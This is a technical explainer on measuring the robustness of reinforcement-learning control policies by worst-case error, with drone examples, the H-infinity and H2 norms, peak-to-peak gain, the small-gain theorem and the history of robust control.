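# Worst-case error as a measure of robustness for reinforcement learning policies

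## Learned policies as feedback controllers

Reinforcement learning trains software to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error. The software acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total score over time. Engineers use it to fly drones, balance walking robots and run other machines that once depended on hand-designed controllers. Robust control, an older branch of engineering, deals with controllers that must keep working when a machine differs from its mathematical model or when outside forces disturb it. Its practitioners judge a controller by worst-case error, the largest error that any disturbance from a stated set can cause.

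Researchers have since applied worst-case error to controllers trained with reinforcement learning. It is a natural measure to use because a learned controller sits in a feedback loop like any other. But it fits less well with how these controllers are trained, since training usually aims for good average performance, and a controller that performs well on average can still perform very badly in the worst case.

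### From rewards to a feedback loop

The vocabulary is small. A *state* is a full description of the machine and its surroundings at one moment: for a drone, its position, velocity, tilt and rotation, and the wind around it. An *action* is a command, such as a level of thrust. The *policy* is the rule that picks the action, nowadays often a neural network, and it works from an *observation*, which is whatever the sensors report about the state. After each step the environment moves to a new state and yields a *reward*, a single number. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected *return*, the discounted sum of rewards over an episode (one run of the task). Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, give the standard form, which amounts to

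J(π) = E[ r₀ + βr₁ + β²r₂ + … + β^T r_T ]

where π is the policy, r_t is the reward at step t, and E is an average over everything random in the environment. The discount factor β lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. (Most reinforcement learning papers write γ for it, but control theorists use γ for a bound on error, and β avoids the clash.)

For example, Al Tasim and Sun (2026), in *Wind-Aware Reinforcement Learning Control of a Small Quadrotor*, trained a policy to keep a simulated 2.59 kg drone on course through turbulence. At each step the policy receives 23 numbers, including the drone's velocity, tilt and rotation, its distance from where it should be, and an estimate of the wind that a second network infers from the drone's motion. The policy returns four numbers, a change in thrust and three changes in turning force, which the drone adds to the commands of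 a conventional controller. The reward subtracts one point per metre of horizontal error and, in level flight, one point per metre of vertical error. It also subtracts a little for effort and for jerky commands, and adds 0.05 for each step that the drone stays in the air. A crash ends the episode and subtracts 100 points. With the discount factor β at 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% as much as the same reward now.

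After training, the reward no longer affects the flight, but the policy and the drone continue to affect each other. When wind pushes the drone sideways, the next observation contains a larger distance from the path, and the policy outputs a different thrust and tilt. The drone leans into the wind and drifts back, which changes the next observation, and the cycle repeats many times a second. Control engineers call the policy and the drone together the *closed loop* and describe it by its input and output. The input is the *disturbance*, w, which the policy does not choose. In this example it is the wind. The output is the *error signal*, e, which is the drone's distance from the path and should stay small. This description is the same whether the policy is a neural network or an explicit formula.

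The conventional controller in the same simulation shows the limits of this kind of feedback. It has no wind estimate, so it corrects only after the drone has moved off the path. In a steady wind, the drone settles at the distance from the path where the correcting force equals the wind's push. That push grows roughly with the square of the wind speed, but the controller may not tilt the drone beyond 35 degrees. Al Tasim and Sun attribute its failures in strong wind to this limit, because above some wind speed the correcting force can no longer balance the push and the drone drifts away. Even below that speed, the error grows faster than the wind speed. When the mean wind tripled from 4 m/s to 12 m/s, the conventional controller's typical error rose from 0.65 m to 2.74 m. With the learned policy added, it rose from 0.51 m to 1.03 m.

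### Where disturbances enter

Wind is only one way in. Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022), in *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*, separated three entry points and built a version of each for a simulated drone:

- **Observations.** They added errors to the drone's measured state. The policy then responds to a position the drone does not occupy, and a drone that reads itself as half a metre too far left will fly half a metre too far right.
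- **Actions.** They altered the thrust that each motor was told to produce, so that the command and the result differed.
- **Dynamics.** They applied a wind force at the drone's centre of mass.

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a collection of more than sixty simulated test tasks, uses much the same division and presents it as a chain. The policy receives a distorted version D_s(s) of the true state s and picks an action a. The machine then carries out D_a(a), and the environment responds according to dynamics P that may differ from the nominal dynamics P⁰. The collection also allows for distorted rewards, which matter while a policy is still learning.

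A policy trained in simulation faces all of these as soon as it leaves the simulator. Many simulators model sensor noise as a random error of fixed size, independent from one moment to the next. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that real sensor noise varies with motion, temperature and lighting, and that errors tend to persist from one moment to the next. Simulated motors often respond instantly and in exact proportion to the command, but real motors lag and have dead zones. Battery voltage drops under load and with age, which lowers the maximum torque the motors can deliver, and few simulators include this effect. Turbulence is chaotic, so no simplified model captures it fully. Training can add to the problem, because optimizing for high return will exploit the simulator's errors, and part of the policy's score may then depend on physics that does not exist.

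A policy can transfer to a real system even if it was trained in an imperfect simulator. In *Dynamics-Invariant Quadrotor Control using Scale-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Vaidya and Keshavan (2025) varied the simulated drone's size, mass and thrust at the start of every training episode, added noise to its state, and applied random gusts of up to 2 m/s. They then flew a small real drone more than 200 times, sometimes in wind or with a swinging load, and report tracking errors below 0.05 m at speeds of up to 2 m/s. These flights are good evidence that the policy copes with the conditions tested, but they don't show how large the error could get under the least favourable gust of the same strength. Measuring that would require a different experiment.

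Model errors can count as disturbances too. While hovering, a drone 10% heavier than its model behaves like the model with a constant extra downward pull. Unlike a gust, however, the discrepancy from a weak battery or a slow motor depends on the commands the policy has just given, so it forms a second feedback loop around the first. Much of robust control exists because of this dependence. In a stable linear system (one whose response is proportional to its input), a limited outside push can produce only a limited error, but a model error can make the system unstable, with oscillations that grow until something breaks.

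### Maximum over what?

The term "worst case" is meaningful only if we specify which variables the maximum is taken over. The drone's distance from its path depends on the time t during the flight, the wind, the errors in its observations, its true physical properties, and its starting state. A worst-case figure takes the maximum over some of these and fixes or averages over the others, so two figures with the same name can measure quite different things.

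Suppose someone flies the drone four times on different days and notes the largest path error in each flight: 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 3.0 m. The average of the four is 1.2 m. That number contains a maximum, but the maximum is over time. Over wind it is an average:

(1/N) Σᵢ maxₜ eᵢ(t), where i numbers the flights.

The worst-case error over time and the sampled winds is 3.0 m. Over all possible winds, it is at least that large and may be much larger. Anyone who treated 1.2 m as a safe distance from a wall would have hit it on one of the four days.

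Some published results report maximum error. *WESPR* (Habib, Manjunath et al., 2026) tests a planner that routes a small drone around rough air. The drone flew each path five times past household fans in a 3 m by 1.8 m arena, and the paper reports an average reduction of 35.6% in maximum deviation from the path. The planner is not a learned policy, but the measurement would be the same if it were. The result is useful for comparing planners, but five flights per path past a few fans cannot bound the deviation in other airflow.

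Al Tasim and Sun take the average and the maximum in the opposite order. They report a "worst-case RMSE" for winds of 13 to 15 m/s, above the range used in training. A flight's root-mean-square error (RMSE) is the square root of its squared error averaged over time, and the worst case is the largest RMSE among the 90 test flights. This was 3.8 m with the learned policy and 47 m without it. Since a root-mean-square can never exceed the peak, the drone in the 3.8 m flight must have been at least that far off its path at some moment, and probably further. The 90 winds were also a sample, from a simulator that capped the mean horizontal wind at 20 m/s.

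Even so, the outer maximum shows a difference that an average would obscure. Across those flights, the mean error was 5.19 m with the conventional controller and 1.30 m with the policy, a ratio of four, while the ratio of the maximum errors was twelve. The conventional controller lost the drone entirely in a handful of flights rather than performing uniformly worse, and five of the 90 flights had errors above 15 m.

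The size of the set matters as much as the choice of variable. Gu and colleagues let a disturbance change at every step or only once per episode, and let it be random or adversarial, meaning that an optimiser picks it to do harm. A disturbance that may change at every step may also stay constant, so its worst case is at least as large as that of a disturbance with the same strength limit that may change only once per episode. A claim of robustness to "wind of up to 5 m/s" is incomplete without a limit on how fast the wind may change.

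### How robust control arose

Engineers who designed feedback amplifiers in the 1920s and 1930s already cared about components that differed from their specifications. Control theorists largely set this concern aside after the 1950s, when they turned to optimal control. The leading method, linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, computes a controller from a linear model of the *plant*, the system being controlled. If the model is correct, no other controller has a lower expected cost under random noise.

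The models used to design linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controllers were inaccurate, and Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, date the resulting crisis to 1975. An LQG controller for a Trident submarine had made the vessel surface unexpectedly in simulations of moderately rough seas, and a design for the F-8C Crusader aircraft had also given disappointing results. In 1978 John Doyle showed with a simple counterexample that an LQG controller can have a vanishingly small stability margin. The margin is the amount by which the plant may differ from its model before the loop becomes unstable, so a controller could be optimal for its model and still fail on almost any real machine. A reinforcement learning policy with the best score in its simulator may fail for the same reason.

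George Zames, an engineer at McGill University in Montreal, developed much of the theory for controlling systems that lack precise models. According to *The Legacy of George Zames* (1998), a tribute published after his death, he saw "two kinds of systems", those with precise models and those without, and thought the second kind were the ones to study. The tribute traces the approach to papers from 1966 that treated a system as a black box, known only by how strongly it can amplify its input. The small-gain theorem in those papers shows that a loop of two stable systems stays stable if the product of their amplifications is below one. An engineer can apply the theorem to a model error knowing only a limit on the error's size. In 1981 Zames brought the H-infinity norm into control theory. The norm measures the greatest amplification of a linear system, and during the 1980s control theorists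 worked out how to design controllers that keep it small.

The worst-case treatment of noise was partly a by-product of dealing with model error. Doyle (1996), in *Robust and optimal control*, recalls that the main motive was stability when the plant is uncertain, and that the field compromised on performance "to get one norm that let us do everything". Doyle considered adversarial noise that is always at the most sensitive frequency, taken alone, a misguided model of most real noise. Its advantage was that the same mathematics covered both noise and model error.

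### Two different aims

In robust control, the first requirement is stability, meaning that a disturbance of limited size should cause an error of limited size for every plant in the stated set. The second is a numerical bound on that error. In reinforcement learning, the objective is high expected return. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) makes a similar distinction, describing traditional robust control as concerned with stability independent of any reward function. It also distinguishes worst-case training from training on many randomly varied simulators, as Vaidya and Keshavan did, because the latter still maximises an average.

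The drone's reward shows how much the two aims can differ. It deducts 100 points once for a crash, so a policy that crashes in one flight out of a thousand loses 0.1 points of expected return through that penalty, before discounting. The policy would lose as much by straying an extra 10 cm from the path for a single step on every flight. A larger penalty would give each crash more weight, but a rare enough crash would still have little effect on the average. Robust versions of reinforcement learning, such as the robust Markov decision process, replace the average over environments with a minimum, but their objective is still the return.

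*Trajectory Tracking Control Design for Autonomous Helicopters with Guaranteed Error Bounds* (2026) takes the older approach of deriving, for each controller, a region that the helicopter's tracking error cannot leave as long as the disturbances stay within stated limits. In the manoeuvre tested, the errors under two of the controllers covered only 40% and 38% of their guaranteed regions. Some of that gap may be room for disturbances that the manoeuvre never produced. The rest arises because the derivation overestimates the possible error. In both cases, an operator who must keep the whole region clear of obstacles has to clear more space than this manoeuvre needed.

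## How worst-case error is defined: gains and the H-infinity norm

A strong gust pushes a drone further off its path than a weak one, so the worst-case error is undefined without a limit on the disturbance's strength. Control theorists usually avoid setting a limit by dividing the size of the error signal by the size of the disturbance. They call the largest value of this ratio over all disturbances the *gain* of the closed loop.

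Two ways of measuring the size of a signal are common. For a disturbance with values w(0), w(1), w(2), … at successive time steps, the *energy* is the sum of the squares,

‖w‖₂² = |w(0)|² + |w(1)|² + |w(2)|² + …

and the *peak* is the largest absolute value,

‖w‖∞ = maxₜ |w(t)|.

If w has several components, such as wind in three directions, |w(t)| is the length of the vector. The word "energy" is used loosely, since the energy of a path error is measured in square metres rather than joules. A push of 2 that lasts one step and a push of 1 that lasts four steps both have energy 4, but the first has twice the peak.

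With either measure, and with the loop starting at rest, the gain is

gain = sup ‖e‖ / ‖w‖, over all disturbances w other than zero.

The supremum (sup) is the smallest number that no ratio exceeds. The definition uses it instead of the maximum because the ratio may get arbitrarily close to that number without reaching it. *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation* (Lee and Lee, 2025) applies this definition to a drone policy trained with reinforcement learning. It measures both signals by the square root of their energy, averaged over any random noise in the system.

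A wind that never stops has infinite energy, so the definition for finite-energy signals does not directly apply to it. The usual remedy is to cut off both the disturbance and the error at some time T and require the bound to hold for every T. Khong and van der Schaft (2017) note in *The converse of the passivity and small-gain theorems for input-output maps* that this gives the same gain as the finite-energy definition for any system whose error does not depend on future disturbances.

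### Three measures of one loop

Suppose that a single unit push moves a drone 1 m to the right at once. At the next step the drone is still 1 m to the right, at the step after that it is 1 m to the left because the policy has overcorrected, and from then on it is back on its path. The sequence 1, 1, −1, 0, 0, … is the loop's *impulse response*. If the loop is linear and does not change over time, the effects of successive pushes simply add up:

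e(t) = w(t) + w(t−1) − w(t−2).

Suppose the pushes are white noise with mean 0 and variance 1, so they are random and uncorrelated from one step to the next. The variances of the three terms add up to 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, so the root-mean-square error is √3, or about 1.73. This is the loop's **H2 norm**. For any stable linear system with one disturbance and one error signal, the H2 norm is the square root of the energy of the impulse response.

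The H2 norm is an average-case measure, since nobody chooses the noise to do harm. In the lecture notes *Interpretations for Standard Optimization Setup*, Megretski (2004) proves that, for a single error signal, the H2 norm also equals the largest error that a disturbance of unit energy can cause at any one moment. In the example, pushes of −1, 1 and 1, each divided by √3, have a total energy of 1 and produce an error of 3/√3 = √3 at the third step.

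**The H-infinity norm.** Now measure both signals by energy. Squaring e(t) and summing over time gives three times the disturbance energy plus some cross terms. The products of neighbouring pushes occur once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel, which leaves

‖e‖₂² = 3‖w‖₂² − 2 Σₜ w(t) w(t−2).

Because −2ab is never larger than a² + b², the last term is at most 2‖w‖₂². The error energy is therefore at most five times the disturbance energy, and the gain is at most √5, or about 2.24. A disturbance gets close to this bound if each push is the opposite of the push two steps earlier, as in the repeating pattern 1, 0, −1, 0. The error then settles into 2, 1, −2, −1, with an energy of 10 per cycle, compared with 2 for the disturbance.

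If the disturbance stops after n non-zero pushes, the ratio of the energies is 5 − 2/n. The ratio is 3 for one push and 4.8 for ten, and it never reaches 5. Control theorists call the energy gain of a stable linear system its *H-infinity norm*, after the Hardy space H∞, a class of functions that includes the frequency response of any such system.

**The peak-to-peak gain.** If no push is larger than 1, the error is at most 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Pushes of −1, 1 and 1 reach this bound, since the error at the third step is 1 + 1 − (−1) = 3. Stanford University's *The ℓ∞ induced norm* (2008) derives the general rule that the peak-to-peak gain equals the sum of the absolute values of the impulse response. The worst disturbance is a series of full-size pushes whose signs are those of the impulse response in reverse order. A steady push is therefore worst for a loop whose impulse response never changes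 sign, while a push that changes direction is worst for a loop that overshoots.

In this loop, the repeating pattern 1, 1, −1, −1 reaches both the energy gain and the peak-to-peak gain, but in most loops the two measures have different worst disturbances. Boyd and Doyle (1987) point out in *Comparison of peak and RMS gains for discrete-time systems* that a system can have a small response at every frequency and still greatly amplify the peaks of a signal. They prove that the peak-to-peak gain is at most (2n + 1) times the H-infinity norm, where n is the number of state variables. The example has two state variables, which are the last two pushes, so the bound is 5√5, or about 11.2, while the actual peak-to-peak gain is 3. For a drone with twelve state variables the factor is 25, which makes the H-infinity norm a weak guide to how much clearance the drone needs from a wall. An engineer who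 cares about clearance can compute the peak-to-peak gain of a linear loop directly, to any desired accuracy, because *On Computing the Worst-Case Peak Gain of Linear Systems* (1992) gives bounds on the part of the infinite sum that is left out.

### The peak of the frequency response

Engineers usually compute the H-infinity norm from sine waves. A stable linear loop that receives a sine wave settles into an error of the same frequency, with a different amplitude and a delay. In the example, let θ be the angle by which the wave advances at each step. The amplitude then grows by the factor |H(θ)|, where

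|H(θ)|² = |1 + e^(−iθ) − e^(−2iθ)|² = 3 − 2 cos 2θ.

A constant push (θ = 0) and a push that changes sign at every step (θ = π) both have a gain of 1. A wave that repeats every eight steps has a gain of √3, and a wave that repeats every four steps has a gain of √5. This is the largest gain at any frequency, so the H-infinity norm is √5. The H2 norm is the square root of the average of |H(θ)|² over all frequencies. That average is 3, so the H2 norm is √3.

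With several disturbances and several error signals, the response at each frequency is a matrix, and the definition becomes

‖H‖∞ = max over θ of σ_max(H(θ)).

Here σ_max, the *largest singular value*, is the greatest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. Suppose that, at some frequency, a unit gust from the side moves the drone 1 m sideways, and a unit gust from ahead moves it 1 m sideways and 1 m backwards, which is 1.41 m in total. A unit gust from a direction between the two can move it 1.62 m, so testing only those two directions would miss the worst case.

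The frequency peak and the energy gain are equal because finite-energy signals are combinations of sine waves. By Parseval's theorem, a signal's energy is the integral of its energy over all frequencies. The loop multiplies the energy at each frequency by no more than the square of the peak, so it can't multiply the total by more than that. Frazzoli (2011), in *I/O Stability*, completes the proof with a disturbance at the worst frequency that fades in or out very slowly. Nearly all of its energy lies close to that frequency, so its amplification approaches the peak. The slides also show that the norm is below a trial value γ exactly when a certain matrix, built from the model and γ, has no purely imaginary eigenvalue. A computer can therefore approximate the norm by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it.

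Both halves of the argument need a stable loop. Take e(t) = 2e(t−1) + w(t), in which any error doubles at every step. The frequency formula gives a peak of 1 for this loop, although its energy gain is infinite. Wang and Tang (2026), in *Zeroth-Order Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization with Convex Liftings*, avoid the trap by defining the cost of a policy through the disturbances themselves. Their machine is linear, their policy multiplies the state by a matrix K, and the cost is the square root of

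Σₜ [ x(t)ᵀQx(t) + u(t)ᵀRu(t) ]

for the worst disturbance of at most unit energy. In this sum x is the state, u is the policy's command, and the matrices Q and R set the weight of each. The error signal thus includes effort as well as distance from the target. If the cost counts every part of the state and the disturbance can reach every part, the worst-case cost is finite exactly when the loop is stable. It grows without limit as K approaches the edge of the stable set. Wang and Tang also recall a classical result that limits what a neural network could add here: if the machine is linear and the policy observes the whole state, some fixed matrix K already achieves the lowest worst-case cost possible.

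### Nonlinear loops and stored energy

If the policy is a neural network or the machine's physics is nonlinear, the loop has no frequency response in this sense. A sine wave can produce errors at other frequencies, and the effect of two disturbances together is no longer the sum of their separate effects. The energy gain can still be defined, with some changes.

One change allows for the starting state. A drone that begins away from its path has some error even with no disturbance at all, and the ratio would then be infinite. The definition of a gain of at most γ therefore includes an allowance:

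Σ |e(t)|² ≤ γ² Σ |w(t)|² + V(x₀).

Both sums run from step 0 to step T−1, x₀ is the starting state, and the inequality must hold for every T and every disturbance. Megretski likewise explains that the extra term lets the error energy exceed γ² times the disturbance energy, but only by a limited amount.

The function V is more useful than it looks. Suppose that V is zero at rest and never negative, and that at every step

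V(x(t+1)) − V(x(t)) ≤ γ²|w(t)|² − |e(t)|².

Adding up these inequalities from step 0 to step T−1 cancels every intermediate value of V and gives the energy bound above. A function that satisfies the inequality at each step is called a *storage function*, and the inequality is called the *dissipation inequality*. *The Infinite-Dimensional Standard and Strict Bounded Real Lemmas in Continuous Time* (2021) interprets it as saying that, over any period, a system stores no more energy than its surroundings supply. The inequality is useful in practice because it replaces a condition on infinitely many disturbance sequences with a condition on single steps.

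The example loop has a storage function for γ² = 5. Write a for the previous push and b for the push before it, which together make up the state. Then

V(a, b) = 3a² + 2b² − 2ab

satisfies the dissipation inequality, and the right-hand side exceeds the left by exactly (w + b)². The difference is never negative, which proves again that the gain is at most √5. It is zero only if w = −b, when each push is the opposite of the push two steps earlier, and that is the four-step disturbance found before.

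According to *LMI Properties and Applications in Systems, Stability, and Control Theory* (2019), the H-infinity norm of a discrete-time linear system is below γ if and only if a certain matrix inequality has a solution, and any solution yields a quadratic storage function like the one above. For a nonlinear system, the storage function V need not be quadratic, and *Improved Small-Signal L2 Gain Analysis for Nonlinear Systems* (2023) describes finding it as non-trivial. In *L2-gain analysis of nonlinear systems and nonlinear state feedback H∞ control*, van der Schaft related the gain of smooth nonlinear systems to partial differential inequalities of the Hamilton–Jacobi type, which are usually hard to solve. Later methods search for V with a computer and then verify it.

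In a nonlinear loop, the ratio of error to disturbance can also depend on the size of the disturbance. In a linear loop, doubling the disturbance doubles the error, so the ratio stays the same. In Al Tasim and Sun's simulation, the conventional controller's error grew faster than the wind speed, so a ratio measured in light wind would have been too low for strong wind. Measuring the disturbance as a force instead of a wind speed removes part of this discrepancy, but not the part caused by the tilt limit. No finite gain exists in winds strong enough to carry the drone away.

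Gains for nonlinear loops therefore often hold only within stated limits. In *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026) define performance on a set of states and a set of disturbances. They require that the dissipation inequality hold on those sets and that a loop starting inside the set of states never leave it. Without the second requirement, a disturbance could push the loop into states where the inequality may not hold.

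The peak-to-peak gain has a nonlinear counterpart as well, called *input-to-state stability*. In the version that *Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies to a learned policy, the size of the state at step k is at most

Mλᵏ + α(‖w‖∞).

The term Mλᵏ accounts for the decaying effect of the starting state, and α is an increasing function that is zero at zero. In a linear loop, α can be a straight line. A curved α allows strong disturbances to do disproportionate harm, but then no single number describes the loop.

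### The gain as a game

Moving all the terms of the energy bound to one side gives a payoff,

J = Σₜ ( |e(t)|² − γ²|w(t)|² ),

and a game. An adversary chooses the disturbance, earns the energy of the error, and pays γ² for each unit of disturbance energy. If the loop starts at rest, its gain is at most γ exactly when no disturbance earns the adversary a profit.

In the example, the adversary breaks even at a penalty weight of 5. At a weight of 4.5, five non-zero pushes in the pattern 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, … score 23 and incur a penalty of 22.5, for a net score of 0.5. Doubling all the pushes quadruples the net score, so the adversary can raise it without limit. At a weight of 5 or more, the adversary does best by not pushing at all, which scores zero. In linear loops, the best net score is typically either zero or unlimited, which is why γ can serve both as a bound on the gain and as a penalty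 weight.

In the game with a penalty of 5, the storage function V(a, b) is the most that the adversary can still add to its score from the state (a, b). One unit push from rest adds 1 to the score and subtracts a penalty of 5, which leaves the adversary at −4. Since V(1, 0) = 3, the adversary can then raise its score to at most −1.

One can design a policy by adding an adversary that maximises the payoff while the policy minimises it. *Synthesizing Safety in Infinite-Horizon Optimal Control for Disturbed High-Relative-Degree Systems* (2026) states that, in continuous time, a solution of this game that also stabilises the loop guarantees a gain of at most γ, and that the lowest γ with such a solution is the best any policy can achieve. The game suits reinforcement learning because its payoff is a sum over time, like any other return, and two learned policies can play against each other.

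Lee and Lee set the discount factor β to 1 when they connect the game to the H-infinity norm. With β below 1, the game bounds only discounted energies, so a loop can have a finite discounted gain and still be unstable. For example, with β = 0.99, an error that grows by 0.4% per step has a finite discounted energy, because its square grows by 0.8% per step while its weight falls by 1%. The error itself still doubles about every 174 steps.

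### Model errors and the small-gain theorem

So far the disturbance has come from outside. To represent a model error, which depends on what the loop is doing, let an unknown system Δ take the error signal as its input and add its output to the disturbance:

w = d + Δ(e),

where d is the part that still comes from outside. Assume only that Δ is stable and that its energy gain is at most δ. For the example loop,

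‖e‖₂ ≤ √5 ‖w‖₂ ≤ √5 (‖d‖₂ + δ‖e‖₂).

If √5·δ is less than 1, collecting the terms in e gives

‖e‖₂ ≤ √5 / (1 − √5·δ) × ‖d‖₂.

The loop thus tolerates any perturbation of this kind with a gain below 1/√5, or about 0.447. (For signals that might have infinite energy, the same steps apply up to each time T.) The error gets worse as δ approaches this limit, with the bound on the gain rising from 2.24 to about 4.0 at δ = 0.2 and about 21 at δ = 0.4.

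This is Zames's small-gain theorem, with √5·δ as the product of the two gains. The theorem doesn't require either system to be linear, so it also applies to a loop that contains a neural network, provided a valid bound on the gain is known. Because of this theorem, the H-infinity norm covers both disturbances and model errors with one number. In the example, the loop amplifies an outside disturbance by at most √5 and tolerates any model error with a gain below 1/√5.

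The limit of 0.447 is exact if Δ may be any stable linear system. Shukla and Bamieh (2024), in *Localization Phenomena in Large-Scale Networked Systems*, state the theorem as an if-and-only-if result for linear systems and call the reciprocal of the norm the "robust stability margin". They also show how to construct a perturbation that destabilises the loop at the limit: scale the error signal by the margin and delay it so that it returns in step with the oscillation at the worst frequency. The delay needed in the example is not a whole number of steps, but a simple filter produces the same effect:

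w(t) = 0.618 w(t−1) + 0.276 e(t) − 0.447 e(t−1).

This filter has a gain of 0.447 at every frequency. When its inputs are the errors 2, 1, −2, −1, it outputs the pushes 1, 0, −1, 0. Those pushes cause the same errors, so the oscillation continues forever with no outside disturbance.

For narrower kinds of model error, the limit can be too cautious. If Δ is a fixed multiple k of the current error, the example loop is stable for every k between −1 and 0.5, but the small-gain theorem guarantees stability only between −0.447 and 0.447. More generally, *Generalized Necessary and Sufficient Robust Boundedness Results for Feedback Systems* (2021) notes that when a perturbation has no memory, the small-gain condition is sufficient for stability but not necessary. A multiple that varies at random is less dangerous than one that an adversary controls. If each push is the previous error times a fresh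 random number with mean zero, a companion theorem in Megretski's notes, which uses the H2 norm, guarantees stability as long as the standard deviation of that number is below 1/√3, or about 0.577.

Real model errors often respond to something other than the error signal. A slow motor acts on the policy's commands, so the gain that matters for stability is the one from the disturbance to the commands. Megretski combines the outside disturbance and the output of Δ into one input, and the error and the signal that enters Δ into one output. If the gain from this combined input to this combined output and the gain of Δ are both below 1, then the gain from the outside disturbance to the error also stays below 1. Engineers choose units and weights so that 1 is the right threshold for each signal. Δ can also include unwanted parts of a model. In one of Megretski's examples, a simple formula replaces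 a time delay, and Δ represents the difference between the two.

A designer can also set a limit on the H-infinity norm and optimise something else. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2019), in *Policy Optimization for H2 Linear Control with H∞ Robustness Guarantee*, minimise an upper bound on the H2 norm, an average-case cost, among policies whose H-infinity norm is below a set value. Ordinary training could produce a policy that exceeds this limit, because the cost being minimised stays finite at the edge of the permitted set. They prove that two of their three update rules keep the policy within the limit at every step, even though neither rule enforces it explicitly.

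## What a single worst-case figure captures and what it leaves out

A bound on the gain holds for every disturbance in the set, including those that nobody thought to test. Random testing can't give the same assurance. Consider the loop

e(t) = 0.99e(t−1) + w(t),

in which 1% of the error fades at each step. If each push is +1 or −1 at the toss of a coin, the root-mean-square error is 7.1, and an error of 50 turns up less than once in 30 billion steps. If the push stays at +1, as in a steady wind, the error passes 50 after 69 steps and climbs towards 100. A tester who tried only coin tosses would almost certainly never see this. The H-infinity norm and the peak-to-peak gain of the loop are both 100, so either one covers the steady wind without anyone having to think of it.

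### Good averages without stability margins

By the small-gain theorem, the same bound also covers model errors, whereas good average performance does not guarantee robustness to them. The classic proof is Doyle's *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (1978), which shows that LQG regulators, which minimize average cost, have no guaranteed stability margins.

Doyle's machine is linear and unstable, with two state variables, one command and one noisy measurement. The cost adds the squared command to a squared error with weight q, and random noise of strength σ disturbs the machine. The optimal controller estimates the state from the measurements and responds in proportion to the estimate. Doyle then supposed that the real machine responds to commands m times as strongly as the model, where m is close to 1 and the controller does not know it. The loop is unstable if

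m > 1 + 1/(df), where f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

With q and σ both at 1,000, an actuator 0.1% stronger than its model destabilises the loop. A similar limit applies to weaker actuators. Larger values of q and σ shrink the margin towards zero, although engineers at the time often raised them because they believed this made a controller less sensitive. Having to estimate the state contributes to this sensitivity. In continuous time, an optimal controller that observes the whole state tolerates changes in the actuator's strength of up to a factor of two.

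LQG control is a special case of reinforcement learning, with the negative of the cost as the reward. In *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Venkataraman and Seiler (2018) converted Doyle's example to ten steps per second and searched for a four-parameter policy by following the gradient of the expected reward from 30,000 random starting points. The optimal controller is stable only if the actuator has between 98.02% and 100.07% of its modelled strength. The best policy they found had a cost 8.3% above the optimum and was stable between 96.33% and 101.09% of that strength. They calculated the expected reward exactly instead of estimating it from trial runs, so noisy data cannot explain the narrow range.

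In the paper's second example, a simplified flexible aircraft, a policy's cost was a poor indicator of its robustness. Across 25 searches, the costs ranged from 0.0075 to 0.0085, compared with an optimum of 0.0072, while the change in actuator strength that the policies were guaranteed to tolerate ranged from 1.3% to 31%.

Adding noise during training does not fix the small margins. In Doyle's example, the margins shrink as the noise disturbing the machine gets stronger. An error in the actuator's strength acts inside the control loop, while noise enters from outside. When Venkataraman and Seiler varied the actuator's strength at random during training, the margins grew but performance got worse.

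### Fragile controllers are hard to learn

Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, asked how much data it takes to learn an LQG controller for a linear machine with an unknown parameter. The learner receives N separate recordings of commands and measurements, made earlier under some other policy, and must produce a fixed linear controller. Its *excess cost* is the amount by which the controller's average cost exceeds the optimum. For a single unknown parameter, and once N is large enough, the expected excess cost of any algorithm is at least

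H / (4NF)

for some machine close to the one under study. H measures how steeply the cost rises when the controller is optimal for a slightly wrong parameter value. F is the Fisher information, which measures how precisely one recording pins down the parameter. The nearby machines are there to rule out an algorithm that ignores the data and happens to return the right controller for one machine.

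The bound applies to every learning method that ends in such a controller, so giving the policy a stack of past observations, a common remedy for missing information, does not avoid it. The bound is also nearly tight, since a learner that estimates the parameter by maximum likelihood and then designs the controller as if the estimate were exact has an excess cost that approaches twice the bound as N grows. When there are too few recordings for the bound to apply, a fixed robust controller that ignores the data may do as well as a learned one.

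For a machine modelled on Doyle's, where σ now stands for both the measurement noise and the penalty on control effort, H grows as 2048σ^(−3/2) as σ falls, while F approaches a constant. If σ falls by a factor of 100, the learner needs about 1,000 times as much data for the same excess cost, even though the optimal cost barely changes. Better sensors and a lower effort penalty make the optimal controller more aggressive and bring the loop closer to instability, so a small mistake about the actuator raises the cost sharply. Lee and colleagues call the example contrived, but they find a related difficulty in machines that first move the wrong way after a command. They also show that assuming the wrong form of model can leave an excess cost that more data will not remove. In their example, this excess is proportional to ε²H, where ε is the error in an actuator coefficient that the learner takes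 as known.

This result concerns average cost, not worst-case error. The two are connected because H is large when a small model error does great harm, so even a designer who cares only about average cost has a reason to avoid fragile loops.

### Two loops that change places

An average and a worst case can rank the same two loops in opposite orders. Compare the loop from the previous section, with impulse response 1, 1, −1, to one whose error is always twice the current disturbance:

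| Measure | Loop 1, 1, −1 | Loop e = 2w |
|---|---|---|
| H2 norm (average case) | 1.73 | 2 |
| H-infinity norm | 2.24 | 2 |
| Peak-to-peak gain | 3 | 2 |

If each push is +1 or −1 at random, the 1, 1, −1 loop has an error of 1 on three quarters of the steps and an error of 3 on the rest. The other loop always has an error of 2. The 1, 1, −1 loop is unacceptable if there is a wall 2.5 m from the path, but it is the better choice if the drone must be within 1.5 m of the path as often as possible.

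The 1, 1, −1 loop is also better in a steady wind, where its gain is 1 instead of 2. It is worse only for sine waves that repeat every three to six steps. It ranks second by H-infinity norm because of those frequencies, whether or not real wind has any energy at them.

### Probability

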